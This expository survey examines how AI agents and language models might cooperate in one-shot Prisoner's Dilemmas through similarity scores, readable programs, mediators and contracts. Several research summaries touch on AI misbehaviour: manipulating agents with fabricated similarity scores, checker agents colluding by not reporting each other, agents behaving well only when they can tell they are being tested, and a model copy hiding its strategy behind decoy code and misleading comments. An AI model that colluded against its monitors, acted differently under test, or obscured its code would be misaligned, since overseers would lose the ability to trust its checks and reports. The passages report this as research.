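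Partners are rarely perfect copies. Suppose a partner makes the same choice as the agent with probability *s* and otherwise defects. Cooperating then yields 2*s* on average and defecting yields 1, so an evidential reasoner cooperates if *s* exceeds one half. If the partner instead makes the opposite choice the rest of the time, defecting yields 3 − 2*s* on average, and *s* must exceed three quarters. Knowing only that two agents are "70% similar" is therefore not enough to determine whether an evidential reasoner should cooperate.

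*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) avoids the dispute between the two theories by modelling an earlier decision, in which two principals each choose a policy to act for them. Each policy receives a single number, a noisy measure of how much the two policies differ, and cooperates if the number is at or below its threshold. A principal's choice of policy affects the number the other policy receives, so ordinary causal reasoning is enough.

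Our Prisoner's Dilemma is one of their cases. Suppose the noise is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and both principals set a threshold of 1, so both policies always cooperate. If Row lowers its threshold to 0.9, the policies differ by 0.1. Row's policy then cooperates 80% of the time, which gains Row 0.2. Column's policy responds to the difference by cooperating only 90% of the time, which loses Row 0.2. Row breaks even, so mutual cooperation is only just an equilibrium. If cooperating gave the partner 3 instead of 2, Row would lose 0.1 overall from the same change. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium.

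Which outcomes can be equilibria depends heavily on how difference is measured. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the measure always gives the same number, the game keeps exactly the equilibria it had before. With a suitably contrived measure, almost any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone can be an equilibrium. One example is an outcome in which Row always cooperates and Column cooperates only two thirds of the time. More natural measures, which treat the players alike and show the least difference between copies, rule out such lopsided results among the best equilibria of games like this one.

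The right signal is not sufficient either. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a more complicated dilemma, in which mutual cooperation gives each player a payoff of −1 and mutual defection −5. When the networks started from scratch and took turns adapting to each other, they generally ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26 over 26 runs. In another 28 runs, each network first learned to do well against both copies of itself and randomly generated opponents. Twenty-six of these runs reached a partly cooperative equilibrium, and the average payoff over all 28 was −2.77. The game and the signal were the same in both sets, so the difference came from what the agents had learned beforehand. Even the networks with this earlier training became less cooperative as they continued to adapt.

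### What language models do with a similarity score

Kundu and colleagues tested whether language models respond to such a number without special training. They gave nine models our Prisoner's Dilemma and told each to maximise its own points. They also told each model that the other agent's decision-making was a given percentage similar to its own, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and that the other agent could see this too. They collected ten responses from each model at each level.

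With no mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When given a similarity score, six of the nine went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. At 100%, it reasoned that defection is dominant and that the other player, thinking the same way, would see this too. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when the similarity score was 80%, then fell to zero as the score rose further. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

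The models that responded to similarity cooperated mostly out of self-interest rather than kindness. When another model classified their written reasoning, their own payoff was an important consideration throughout and the joint payoff was mostly absent, while superrational arguments became more common as similarity rose. Their behavior also changed with the payoffs, as theory predicts. When Kundu and colleagues raised the reward for mutual cooperation to 5 and then 10, which lowers the theoretical threshold for cooperation from 50% to 20% and then 10%, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 cooperated almost every time once the similarity score reached somewhere between 10% and 30%.

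This looks like a capability of the agent, since all nine models had the same payoffs and received the same message, but only some could use them. The capability is brittle, however. When the prompt gave the same information as a percentage of difference, Gemma cooperated only at 0% difference, and Claude stopped cooperating altogether. In a three-player game, where the theoretical threshold is again 50%, Gemini was the only one of the five models tested that cooperated at high rates from 60% upwards.

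The similarity score should matter only if it helps predict how the partner will act. To test whether models treat it that way, Kundu and colleagues told five of them that the score came from a particular test. The ten possible sources included moral dilemmas, expert-level academic questions, a personality questionnaire and the similarity game itself, along with two controls in which an outside process tossed coins or rolled dice on each agent's behalf. The source made little difference. Gemini and Claude cooperated in response to scores that came from pure chance. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored the coin and dice scores, but at a reported similarity of 100% they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively. GPT-5.4 mini defects whatever the score, so its results don't show whether the source matters.

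In a last experiment, the models played each other using similarity scores computed from their actual answers. An average payoff of 1 would mean constant defection, and 2 constant cooperation. The average was 1.02 when the scores measured agreement on the academic questions, where the models' answers differed a lot, and 1.73 when they measured agreement on moral dilemmas. When the models judged for themselves how similar their answers and reasoning on the academic questions were, they rated each other as much more alike, and the average for those questions rose to 1.62. The same five models, playing the same base game, went from almost no cooperation to a good deal of it depending on who measured their similarity and how.

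Cooperation based on similarity therefore requires an agent that gives weight to the likeness in its reasoning and actually resembles its partner in the decision at hand. It also requires something outside the agent, a score that tracks that resemblance, and most of these models did not check whether the score did. A model that cooperates with GPT-5.4 mini because the two agree about moral dilemmas gets 0, while GPT-5.4 mini gets 3. Kundu and colleagues warn that someone could use fabricated scores to manipulate deployed agents in this way.

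## If players can read each other's programs, have the players changed or the game?

A similarity score gives an agent a single number about how its partner will decide. A trading platform could reveal much more by letting each of the two purchasing agents, Row and Column, submit a short program to choose on its behalf, and showing each program the complete text of the other. The text determines what the program will do, so nobody has to guess at a hidden disposition.

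### Choosing a program instead of an action

The agents still play the Prisoner's Dilemma only once. Each writes a program and submits it to the platform without having seen the other's. The platform runs both programs, giving each one its own text and the other's as input. Each program outputs "cooperate" or "defect", and the agents get the payoffs of the base game. This takes no exotic technology, since a program is a file, which a computer can run or compare with another file.

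Suppose both agents submit this program: "If the other program's text is the same as mine, cooperate; otherwise defect." *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, calls it CliqueBot. The table compares it with two simpler programs, with Row's payoff first.

| | CliqueBot | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Always cooperate** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
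| **Always defect** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two CliqueBots have the same text, so they cooperate. If Row switches to any other program, including one not in the table, Column's CliqueBot defects. Row then gets 1 if its new program defects and 0 if it cooperates, so switching lowers its payoff by at least 1. The same is true for Column. The two CliqueBots therefore form a program equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs.

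Neither agent needs a good character for this to work. Even Gauthier's straightforward maximiser has a selfish reason to submit CliqueBot, because it earns at least as much as "always defect" against each of the three programs in the table, and more against another CliqueBot. The platform displays the program and then runs it, which provides the visibility and permanence that Gauthier's argument depends on.

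### Which payoffs can programs reach?

The idea of conditional choice is older than this device. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (Bastianello and Ismail, 2021) traces it to Schelling's work on bargaining in the 1950s and to a 1971 book by Nigel Howard, in which one player at a time can make its action depend on the other's. If both players do this at once, the outcome may be undefined. Suppose one friend will go on vacation if and only if the other goes, while the other will go if and only if the first stays home. No outcome fits both plans. If each instead plans to do whatever the other does, two outcomes fit. CliqueBot avoids this problem because it responds to the other program's text, which cannot change once the programs are running.

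Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013) credit a different Howard, J. V. Howard, with introducing program equilibrium in 1988, and the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz with formalising it in 2004. Tennenholtz also proved that program equilibria can yield any combination of payoffs that the players could produce in the base game, as long as each player gets at least its minimax payoff, the lowest level to which the other player can hold it. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025) compares this theorem with a passage in a 1998 book by the economist Ariel Rubinstein.

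In our game, the minimax payoff is 1, because Column can hold Row to 1 by defecting but no lower. Mutual cooperation pays both players more than that, and so do some unequal arrangements. Suppose the agreed programs make Column always cooperate and Row cooperate only three quarters of the time, and each program defects if the other's text is not the agreed one. Row then averages 2.25 and Column 1.5. Column would earn more if both always cooperated, but if it submits any other program, Row's program defects and Column earns at most 1.

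Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, since a program that ignores what it reads gives the other side no reason to cooperate. Being able to read each other's programs therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't make it inevitable or fair. The agents still have to settle on one of many equilibria and, with text matching, on the exact wording of their programs. If the two manufacturers' engineers independently write the same rule but one types an extra space, both programs defect.

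### Programs that look for proofs

One fix is to have each program examine what the other will do instead of its exact text. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a program called DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches all proofs up to a maximum length for one showing that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If its logic proves only true statements, DUPOC cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it, so no program can exploit it.

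It is much harder to see what two DUPOCs do when they meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on whether the other can prove that the first will, and so on. Critch and colleagues put the question to about 100 graduate students and faculty in computer science, and around 95% guessed that the search would run out and the programs would defect. In fact they cooperate, if the maximum length is large enough. The reason is a result in logic called Löb's theorem, and the argument has four steps:

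1. Logicians have a technique for building sentences that refer to themselves. Use it to write a sentence S that means "if S has a proof, the two programs cooperate".
2. Suppose S has a proof. Checking that proof establishes that S has one, and together with S itself this yields a proof that the programs cooperate.
3. The programs are searching for just such a proof, and they cooperate once they find it. So if S has a proof, the programs cooperate.
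4. The last sentence of step 3 is S. The first three steps have therefore proved S, and since S has a proof, the programs cooperate.

The prediction that the programs will cooperate is self-fulfilling, and neither program has to work through an endless chain of "it knows that I know". Similar reasoning works for programs with different code. Another of the paper's programs cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the other's. Two copies of it cooperate with each other, even though each might seem to be waiting for the other, and they also cooperate with DUPOC.

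Self-fulfilling predictions can also produce defection. CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection", defects only if it finds a proof that its partner will defect, so it never exploits anyone. Yet two CUPODs defect against each other, because each finds a proof that the other will defect. In our game, CUPOD earns 1 against its own copy, while the more suspicious rule earns 2.

A program's payoff also depends on how far it can search for proofs. If CUPOD can check only proofs of up to ten characters, it cannot prove that "always defect" will defect, so it cooperates and gets 0. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof, defects and gets 1. The rules, the opponent and CUPOD's principle are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the program's capacity for reasoning.

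Such searches are slow because trying strings in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. But Critch and colleagues note that two DUPOCs would finish in a fraction of a second if the right proof were the first string they tried. Someone who already has the proof can therefore shorten both searches greatly by having the programs try it first.

### Programs that run each other

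Another repair is to run the other program and see what it does. If both programs always do this, they never finish, because each simulation starts another. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this with a program that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. He compares it to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move.

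Suppose both agents submit this program with a 5% chance of cooperating outright. The chain of simulations ends after 20 runs on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each one before it copies that choice, so both agents get 2. If Row instead submits a program that cooperates with probability *p* against Column's, Column's program cooperates with probability 0.05 + 0.95*p*, and Row's average payoff is 1.1 + 0.9*p*. This payoff is highest when *p* is 1, so Row cannot gain by switching programs. More generally, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if the chance of cooperating outright is at most one half.

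Oesterheld's program can be exploited slightly. Against a program that always defects, it gets 0.95 and the defector gets 1.1, whereas DUPOC would get 1. However, Oesterheld's program needs no logic, and its behavior doesn't depend on how the other program is worded. It does need a platform on which it can safely run the other program.

### What the platform supplies and what the agents supply

All these programs depend on three guarantees: both programs can read each other, the platform runs the programs it displays, and nobody can edit a program after the other has read it. Suppose only Column's program can read. Row's program then does the same thing whatever Column submits, so Column gains 1 by defecting. Row foresees this and defects too. If Row could edit its program late, it could display CliqueBot and then run "always defect". A platform that ran something other than what it displayed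 would create the same problem.

None of these guarantees is the agents' achievement. If we follow Conitzer and Oesterheld's suggestion and treat those who submit the programs as the players, the game has new moves. If we treat the programs as the players, the moves are the same, but each player now has information it lacked in the base game. Either way, the rules have changed. The two descriptions differ on whether CliqueBot's conditional rule is a player's move or part of the player.

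The agents choose the programs, and they can misjudge what a program will do even when they can read all the code. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) found such an error in the paper by Critch and colleagues. The program defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other's defection. Critch and colleagues had posed its match against "always cooperate" as an easy exercise, and gave mutual cooperation as the answer. Duclaux and colleagues prove that it defects against every program once its search limit is large enough. In logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, so if the program is going to defect, "if I cooperate, you defect" is true whatever the other does. Löb's theorem turns this into another self-fulfilling prophecy.

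They also settled what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD, which the earlier paper had left open. DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, so in our game the agent that submitted DUPOC gets 3 and the other gets 0. Both programs are a few lines long and each can read the other in full, but being able to read a program clearly doesn't guarantee understanding it.

Critch and colleagues apply the same division to human institutions. Two organisations might inspect each other's policies, staff and culture, then sign a document stating that each will cooperate because it now knows that the other will. Unlike a contract, the document adds no enforcement. It works only if both organisations already have a DUPOC-like policy of cooperating once they know the other side will, and if the inspections were good enough to show it. Cooperation here depends mostly on the organisations' own policies, though they still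 need access to each other's records.

### Turning transparency up and down

Few agents will ever see each other completely. A company may question another company's model without seeing its inner workings, or may know only who made it. Duclaux and colleagues therefore varied how much programs learn about each other while keeping the programs and payoffs fixed. They used eight programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD, "always cooperate", "always defect" and one modelled on tit for tat. Their Prisoner's Dilemma has the same payoffs as ours for mutual cooperation (2) and a lone defector (3), but lower payoffs for mutual defection (0) and a lone cooperator (−1).

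Duclaux and colleagues worked out how the pairs of programs play by proving theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines, which suggests that AI systems are becoming able to analyze such programs. The outcomes of two pairings depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs, so the researchers ran their analysis under both possible answers.

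When the programs can read each other in full, the equilibria fall into three groups. In the first, the players always cooperate and get 2 each. In the second, they choose at random among three programs, both cooperate with probability 11/18, and each averages 1.5. In the third, they always defect and get 0 each. DUPOC is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and each player chooses it with probability at least 1/9.

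Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs that earn more become more common. With full transparency, every population that started from a random mix ended in full cooperation. Under the other answer to the unsolved problem, 95.9% did. DUPOC sometimes took over the whole population, but more often it coexisted with "always cooperate" and the tit-for-tat program, which cooperate with it and with each other.

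In the model of partial transparency, each program receives a list of probabilities instead of the other program's text, with one probability for each program the other might be. It cooperates if the total probability of the programs it would cooperate with is high enough, and its "caution" is the minimum total it requires. Transparency runs from 0, where the list reveals nothing, to 1, where it identifies the other program exactly.

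Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. With caution at 0.8 and a signal based on how the programs behave, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium and every simulated population reached it. The eight programs and the payoffs were the same at both levels, so the increase in transparency alone caused the shift.

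But the transparency needed for full cooperation depended on the programs. With caution at 0.5, full cooperation became possible at a transparency of 0.14, or 0.07 if the signal was based on similarity of code. With caution at 1, it required full transparency. On a platform with a transparency of 0.3, the less cautious programs can sustain cooperation and the most cautious ones cannot. An observer would attribute cooperation to the rules after comparing platforms, but to the programs after comparing programs on that platform.

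What a signal reveals matters as well as how much. Suppose an agent could replace any program it might submit with one that looks the same to its partner but acts differently. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both agents can do this, then the outcomes of equilibria in which neither agent randomises its choice of program are exactly those of the base game, which in our case means mutual defection. In testing, for example, an agent that can tell a test from a real transaction can behave well in the test and defect in the transaction, so its partner can't base a conditional promise on even a flawless test record.

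Duclaux and colleagues focus mainly on cases where cooperation is harmful. Developers sometimes have AI agents check each other's work. Two agents may each have an incentive to report the other, although both would do better if neither did. If they cooperate by not reporting each other, they are colluding against the people who rely on the checks. These results suggest preventing this by limiting what the agents can learn about each other, which changes the game but not the agents. The experiments used only small, simple programs, so whether this would work on language models is still untested.

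### Can language models write and read such programs?

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested both skills on language models that are now old. To test reading, they showed the models the code of 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates.

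OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time when the code had no comments or telltale class names, and 84% when random strings had also replaced all the other names. Mistral Small was right 40% of the time when it had to answer immediately about the original code, which is worse than a coin toss, and 80% when it reasoned step by step first. Models made more mistakes about programs that use randomness. The test is also easier than a program game. The models had to say how a program treats one very simple partner, whereas an agent in a program game needs to know how the program will treat the one the agent is about to submit.

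In the writing experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had copies of the language model Kimi K2 write programs to play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma against each other. Each pair played ten matches, and between matches each copy saw the other's code and the results and wrote a new program. The researchers told some copies simply to maximise their score, others to do so as cooperatively as possible, and others to deceive where it helped. They repeated the ten-match series ten times for every pairing of instructions. They also used the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid and each loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of their color.

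All three types generally scored best when paired with a cooperative copy. The deceptive and score-maximising types both exploited cooperative copies to some degree, but the deceptive type did not score much better than its opponents. In a simulation in which more successful types spread through a population, both the cooperative and the deceptive type could survive in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the score-maximisers took over in the Coin Game.

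One deceptive copy in the Coin Game wrote a plan to predict its opponent's next move and to hide this behind a decoy function and misleading comments. The rules gave the opponent the program's full text, so the plan relied on the opponent failing to understand the code.

It is less clear that the copies cooperated because they could read each other's code. Their programs examined the opponent's code most in the first match and much less later. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they settled on simple variants of tit for tat, which respond to the opponent's earlier moves and would work just as well if the code were hidden. Playing ten rounds also let them reward and punish each other, which is impossible in a one-shot game. Since all the matches allowed code reading, we can't separate its effect from that of repeated play.

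The same problem affects a further test, in which two copies of the model DeepSeek-V3 independently wrote programs that were supposed to cooperate with similar programs. The programs cooperated on 85.5% of moves over 20 rounds, and after a round of mutual cooperation they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. They were much more tolerant than CliqueBot, but the instructions also advised the models to consider starting cooperatively and to fall back on a strategy such as tit for tat. These experiments establish that the models could write working strategies and largely understand those written by others, but not that they could reach cooperation in a single round by reading code alone.

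### Strategies written in prose

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) keeps strategies as code and uses language models as approximate interpreters of the other side's program. But if a language model has to interpret the program anyway, the strategy need not be code, and Glass (2026) drops the code in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*. He cites an open tournament in 2013 in which programs received each other's source code. Attempts to analyse that code failed so badly that the top three programs ignored it and played at random.

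In Glass's game, each strategy is a short document in ordinary English. One player, the dictator, has a sum of money and either splits it equally or keeps it all, and its decision may depend on the recipient's document. Claude Opus 4.6 read both documents and ruled on what the dictator's strategy implied. Each of the nine strategies played all nine, including itself, in both roles, which required 81 rulings. The winning strategy, with 59.1 points, shares if and only if the recipient would share with it. "Always share" came eighth with 48.1 and "always take" came last with 40.4. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with 79 of the rulings and Claude Fable 5 with 78.

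When the winning strategy plays its own copy, its rule is consistent with both players sharing or both taking, just as two friends who will each go on vacation if the other does could both go or both stay home. The judge chose sharing, which Glass attributes to the arena rather than the strategy. A judge that expected less cooperation could have read the same two documents and chosen taking, leaving both players worse off, so the winner's cooperation is partly due to the arena's rules.

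Glass connects his results to Tewolde and colleagues' finding that stronger reasoners defect more readily in one-shot games. He argues that if such a model cooperates conditionally once others can read its policy, its earlier defection lay "in the information structure as much as in the agent". This fits the theory, since the same self-interested agent that defects in the base game has good reason to submit CliqueBot. But his tournament does not test this argument, because the models judged the strategies and did not have to choose one themselves.

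### How much skill does the opportunity demand?

Cooperation between self-interested agents in a single round requires both the platform's guarantees and agents that can use them. If the programs are hidden, each agent does better by defecting, as in the base game, even if both thoroughly understand Löb's theorem. Two agents that submit "always defect" still get 1 each when they can read each other's programs.

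How much skill agents need depends on what else the platform provides. If it offers a standard CliqueBot that any agent can select from a menu, an agent only has to see that 2 is more than 1, which even a weak model can do. If agents have to write their own programs without consulting each other, text matching is useless, and they need to prove or predict how unfamiliar code will behave. A platform that supplies ready-made proofs, or a safe way to run the other program, falls somewhere in between. The same two models could therefore look equally cooperative on the platform with the menu and very different on the one without it.

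## Do mediators and contracts make agents' skill unnecessary?

A platform can spare its agents the programming by offering to choose for them. Suppose it adds a third action, "delegate", to Row and Column's game. If both agents delegate, the platform cooperates on behalf of both. If only one delegates, the platform defects on that agent's behalf. Either agent may ignore the offer and act for itself. Game theorists call a third party with this role a mediator. In the modified game, with Row's payoff first, the outcomes are:

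| | Cooperate | Defect | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Delegate** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Row gets the same payoff from delegating as from defecting if Column cooperates (3) or defects (1). If Column delegates, Row gets 2 by delegating and 1 by defecting. Delegating therefore weakly dominates defecting, meaning that it is never worse and sometimes better. It also beats cooperating whatever Column does. Row can work this out without knowing anything about Column's character, intelligence or plans.

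Delegating to the platform gives the same payoffs as submitting CliqueBot, the program that cooperates only with its exact copy. Because the platform has already written the program, cooperation can no longer fail because two engineers coded the same rule differently.

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium. If Column is certain to defect, Row gets 1 whether it defects or delegates, so it has no reason to switch. This equilibrium is fragile, because delegating is strictly better if Row thinks there is any chance that Column will delegate too.

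A designer with more power could remove the equilibrium in which both agents defect. Geffner and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Strengthening Nash Equilibria*, do this kind of thing by adding actions that nobody uses in equilibrium. In our game, their simplest construction would let each agent report its partner. If the partner has not delegated, the reporter gets 4 and the partner gets −1. If the partner has delegated, the reporter gets −1 and the partner loses nothing. Two agents that report each other both get −1. Mutual defection is then no longer an equilibrium, since either agent would gain 3 by reporting, and mutual delegation is the only equilibrium left. Because nobody reports in that equilibrium, the designer never has to hand out the reward, and Geffner and Tennenholtz point out that it could even bluff about the extra action. But a designer that can hand out rewards and penalties on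 this scale hardly needs a mediator, because it could simply fine defectors.

### Good mediators and bad ones

Tennenholtz and Dov Monderer developed the general theory of mediators, which *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) summarises. A mediator has a list of messages that players may send it and a rule for acting on behalf of each possible group of senders. If every player uses the mediator and none would gain by being the only one not to, the outcome is a mediated equilibrium. Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that players never need a message more elaborate than "act for me". They also proved that in any symmetric game (one whose players are interchangeable, as in ours), some mediator makes the outcome with the highest total payoff a mediated equilibrium.

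Researchers often get learning agents to cooperate by training each one to maximise everybody's rewards. Ivanov and colleagues argue that this "makes the setting itself more cooperative", although most people would call it a change to the agents. They consider cooperation meaningful only if self-interested agents have no reason to deviate. A mediator meets that condition because any agent can refuse it, and they propose the rate at which agents delegate to the mediator as a general measure of cooperation.

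That rate is a poor measure of the agents alone. In our game, even a completely selfish agent delegates, and it would stop if the mediator began to serve it badly. Ivanov and colleagues also concede that the distinction between agent and game can be unclear, since an agent built to value others' rewards acts the same way as a selfish agent that a third party pays to help.

How badly a mediator can serve its agents depends largely on how it treats refusals. In our game the platform punishes a refusal by defecting, which leaves the delegating agent no worse off, since it would have defected anyway. In other games, punishment can hurt the agents who delegate. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a restaurant-booking platform with one customer who insists on choosing for himself. A punishing mediator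 would send all the other customers to the same restaurant, so he probably wouldn't get a table, and neither would most of them.

Their alternative, the Pareto mediator, never punishes. Each agent submits an action and says whether the mediator may change it. The mediator computes the payoffs from the submitted actions, then looks for changes that raise the delegating agents' total payoff without leaving any of them worse off. In our game, if both agents submit "defect" and delegate, the mediator raises each agent's payoff from 1 to 2. If one submits "defect" and the other "cooperate", it changes nothing, because any change would give the defector less than 3.

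Under this mediator, a well-meaning agent that delegates and submits "cooperate" gets 0 against a partner that delegates and submits "defect". The mediator guarantees only that an agent will do no worse than its own submission would have done. An agent therefore has to submit "defect" to end up cooperating safely, whereas under the punishing mediator it only has to delegate.

For two players, McAleer and colleagues prove that delegating an action to the Pareto mediator is never worse than taking that action oneself. With more players, delegating can be worse. In their simulations with simple learning agents, the punishing mediator matched the Pareto mediator in random games with two players and two actions, but it did progressively worse as the number of players or actions grew. In games with many actions, very few agents delegated to it. Learning agents try different actions, so they rarely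 all delegate at once, and until they do, punishing the rest lowers the delegating agents' own payoffs.

However, the Pareto mediator needs an accurate model of the agents' preferences. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, in *Routing Mediators*, study how a mediator's power depends on the information it has. When McAleer and colleagues gave their mediator a wrong model of the agents' preferences, the agents stopped delegating and did about as well as they would have without a mediator. The option to stop delegating protects agents only if they can tell that the mediator is serving them badly. These agents could learn this by trial and error, but an agent that uses a mediator only once has to judge it in advance.

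### A contract that moves payoffs

A contract leaves the choices with the agents and changes what the choices pay. Suppose Row and Column agree that if only one of them defects, the defector will pay the cooperator an amount *t*. A lone defector then gets 3 − *t* and a lone cooperator gets *t*. Against a cooperator, cooperating pays 2 and defecting pays 3 − *t*. Against a defector, cooperating pays *t* and defecting pays 1. Cooperating is better in both cases if *t* exceeds 1. With *t* at 1.5, the game becomes:

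| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Row defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Under the contract, cooperation strictly dominates, so mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium. Enforcing the contract takes more work than running a mediator, because someone has to observe what each agent did and move the money afterwards. Once the contract is in force, the agents need almost no skill, since even an agent that expects its partner to defect should cooperate.

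Agents still have to agree on the right amount, even when the contract binds them perfectly. With *t* at 0.9, a lone defector keeps 2.1 and a lone cooperator gets 0.9, so both agents defect.

The agents also have to sign the contract. Suppose the contract with *t* at 1.5 takes effect only if both sign, and otherwise they play the base game. If both sign, each gets 2. If either refuses, each gets 1. Signing is never worse than refusing, but if Column is certain to refuse, Row loses nothing by refusing too. The contract removes the bad equilibrium from the game played after signing, but both agents refusing to sign is an equilibrium with the same bad outcome.

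### What commitment devices can achieve in general

Programs, mediators and contracts are all commitment devices. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) proves that for any two-player game with finitely many actions, there is a single set of such devices whose equilibria yield every combination of average payoffs that the players could produce together, provided that each player gets at least its minimax payoff. The devices are voluntary, so either player can always play the original game without one. The well-known "folk theorem" for repeated games, which gives the result its name, covers the same range of payoffs, so commitment devices can make possible in a single play the payoffs that repetition makes possible.

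Kalai and colleagues avoid circular promises like those of the two friends planning a vacation. As with CliqueBot, each device responds only to the other player's device, never to the action it produces. For example, two shops that each advertise a product at $500 cannot both undercut the other's final price by $50, but they can both undercut the other's *advertised* price by $50 and sell at $450. Somebody has to reject ads that don't determine a price, and the paper assigns this to the newspaper or some legal authority.

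Their example for the Prisoner's Dilemma is a divorce in which each spouse may hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with each other and are aggressive towards everyone else, including a spouse without a lawyer. Hiring a flexible lawyer has exactly the same payoffs as delegating to our mediator, but each side brings its own device instead of relying on a central third party. The arrangement works because lawyers know each other's types.

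The theorem goes further than Tennenholtz's result about programs, which covered only payoffs that players can reach by randomising separately. In another of the paper's games, two players each fight or give way. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both give way, each gets 0. Tossing a fair coin to decide who gives way gives each player 5 on average, whereas separate randomising can give both of them at most 3.125. To toss the coin without a referee, each player's device specifies the agreed plan and a secret random number between 0 and 1. The devices add the two numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to decide who fights. If either number is truly random, so is the result, and neither player can rig it. If the devices specify different plans, both players fight.

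As with programs, the players still have to settle on one of many equilibria, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this takes a high degree of coordination. They imagine a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. If the buyer and seller couldn't talk, they would probably sign different contracts.

### Choosing the device is another game

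Kalai and colleagues leave open whether an outside body supplies the devices or the players devise them. If the players devise them, they may use them against each other. Jackson and Wilkie (2002), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, study games in which each player can first promise to pay the other amounts that depend on what both do. The promises are public, binding and free to make. Jackson and Wilkie prove that in some games every equilibrium is inefficient once such promises are possible, even if the original game had an efficient one.

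In one of their examples, two people can each contribute to something that both enjoy. Each gets 2 if both contribute and 0 if neither does. If only one contributes, that person gets −1 and the other gets 4. If each promises to pay the other 2 for contributing, contributing is never worse than not contributing, and mutual contribution becomes an equilibrium.

But Row can do better by promising Column 1.1 for every contribution that *either* of them makes. Row then has to pay Column even when Row itself contributes, which makes contributing a bad choice for Row. Column knows this, so it expects 0.1 from contributing and 0 from holding back. Column therefore contributes alone, and Row gets 2.9 while Column gets 0.1. The total has fallen from 4 to 3, but Row has gained 0.9. Column could gain in the same way, so the efficient pair of promises is not an equilibrium.

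Jackson and Wilkie derive a test from this. A player's "solo payoff" is the most it could get, or get arbitrarily close to, if it alone could make promises. An outcome can survive the opening stage only if it gives each player at least that much. In the contribution game, the solo payoff is 3 and no outcome gives both players 3. In our Prisoner's Dilemma, Row could promise Column slightly more than 1 for cooperating and defect itself, which would leave Row with almost 2. Mutual cooperation gives each agent exactly 2, so it just passes. If a lone defector got 3.5 instead of 3, the same promise would leave Row with almost 2.5, and mutual cooperation would fail the test.

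This result suggests that cooperation needs more than skilled agents and reliable enforcement. These players understand the game perfectly, and a court enforces every promise. Two naive players who made the obvious matching promises and stopped there would get 2 each. The problem is the procedure for making promises, which lets each player rewrite the payoffs alone and without limit. Jackson and Wilkie suggest that where this procedure fails, we should expect other institutions to appear, such as restrictions on permissible contracts or binding arbitration.

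*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) changes the procedure by letting players promise each other only small amounts at a time, over many rounds, and continue only while everyone agrees. In the paper's example, an equilibrium gives both players 0, while an outcome with a higher total gives Row 10 and Column −3. With a limit of 1 per round, Row promises Column another 1 in each of six rounds, after which that outcome gives Row 4 and Column 3. If either player departs from the plan, both stop making promises and play the original equilibrium. Because of the limit, no single round of promises is large enough to destroy that equilibrium, so the threat to return to it remains credible. Geffner and colleagues prove that, apart from some degenerate cases, players can use this procedure to reach any division of the highest total payoff that leaves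 everyone better off than in the original equilibrium.

The paper distinguishes what players can reach from what they will reach, since the plans are intricate and players may disagree about how to divide the gains. It proposes publishing explicit plans and setting a default division, such as equal shares, for players who haven't agreed on one. Both remedies provide outside help with something the agents might have lacked.

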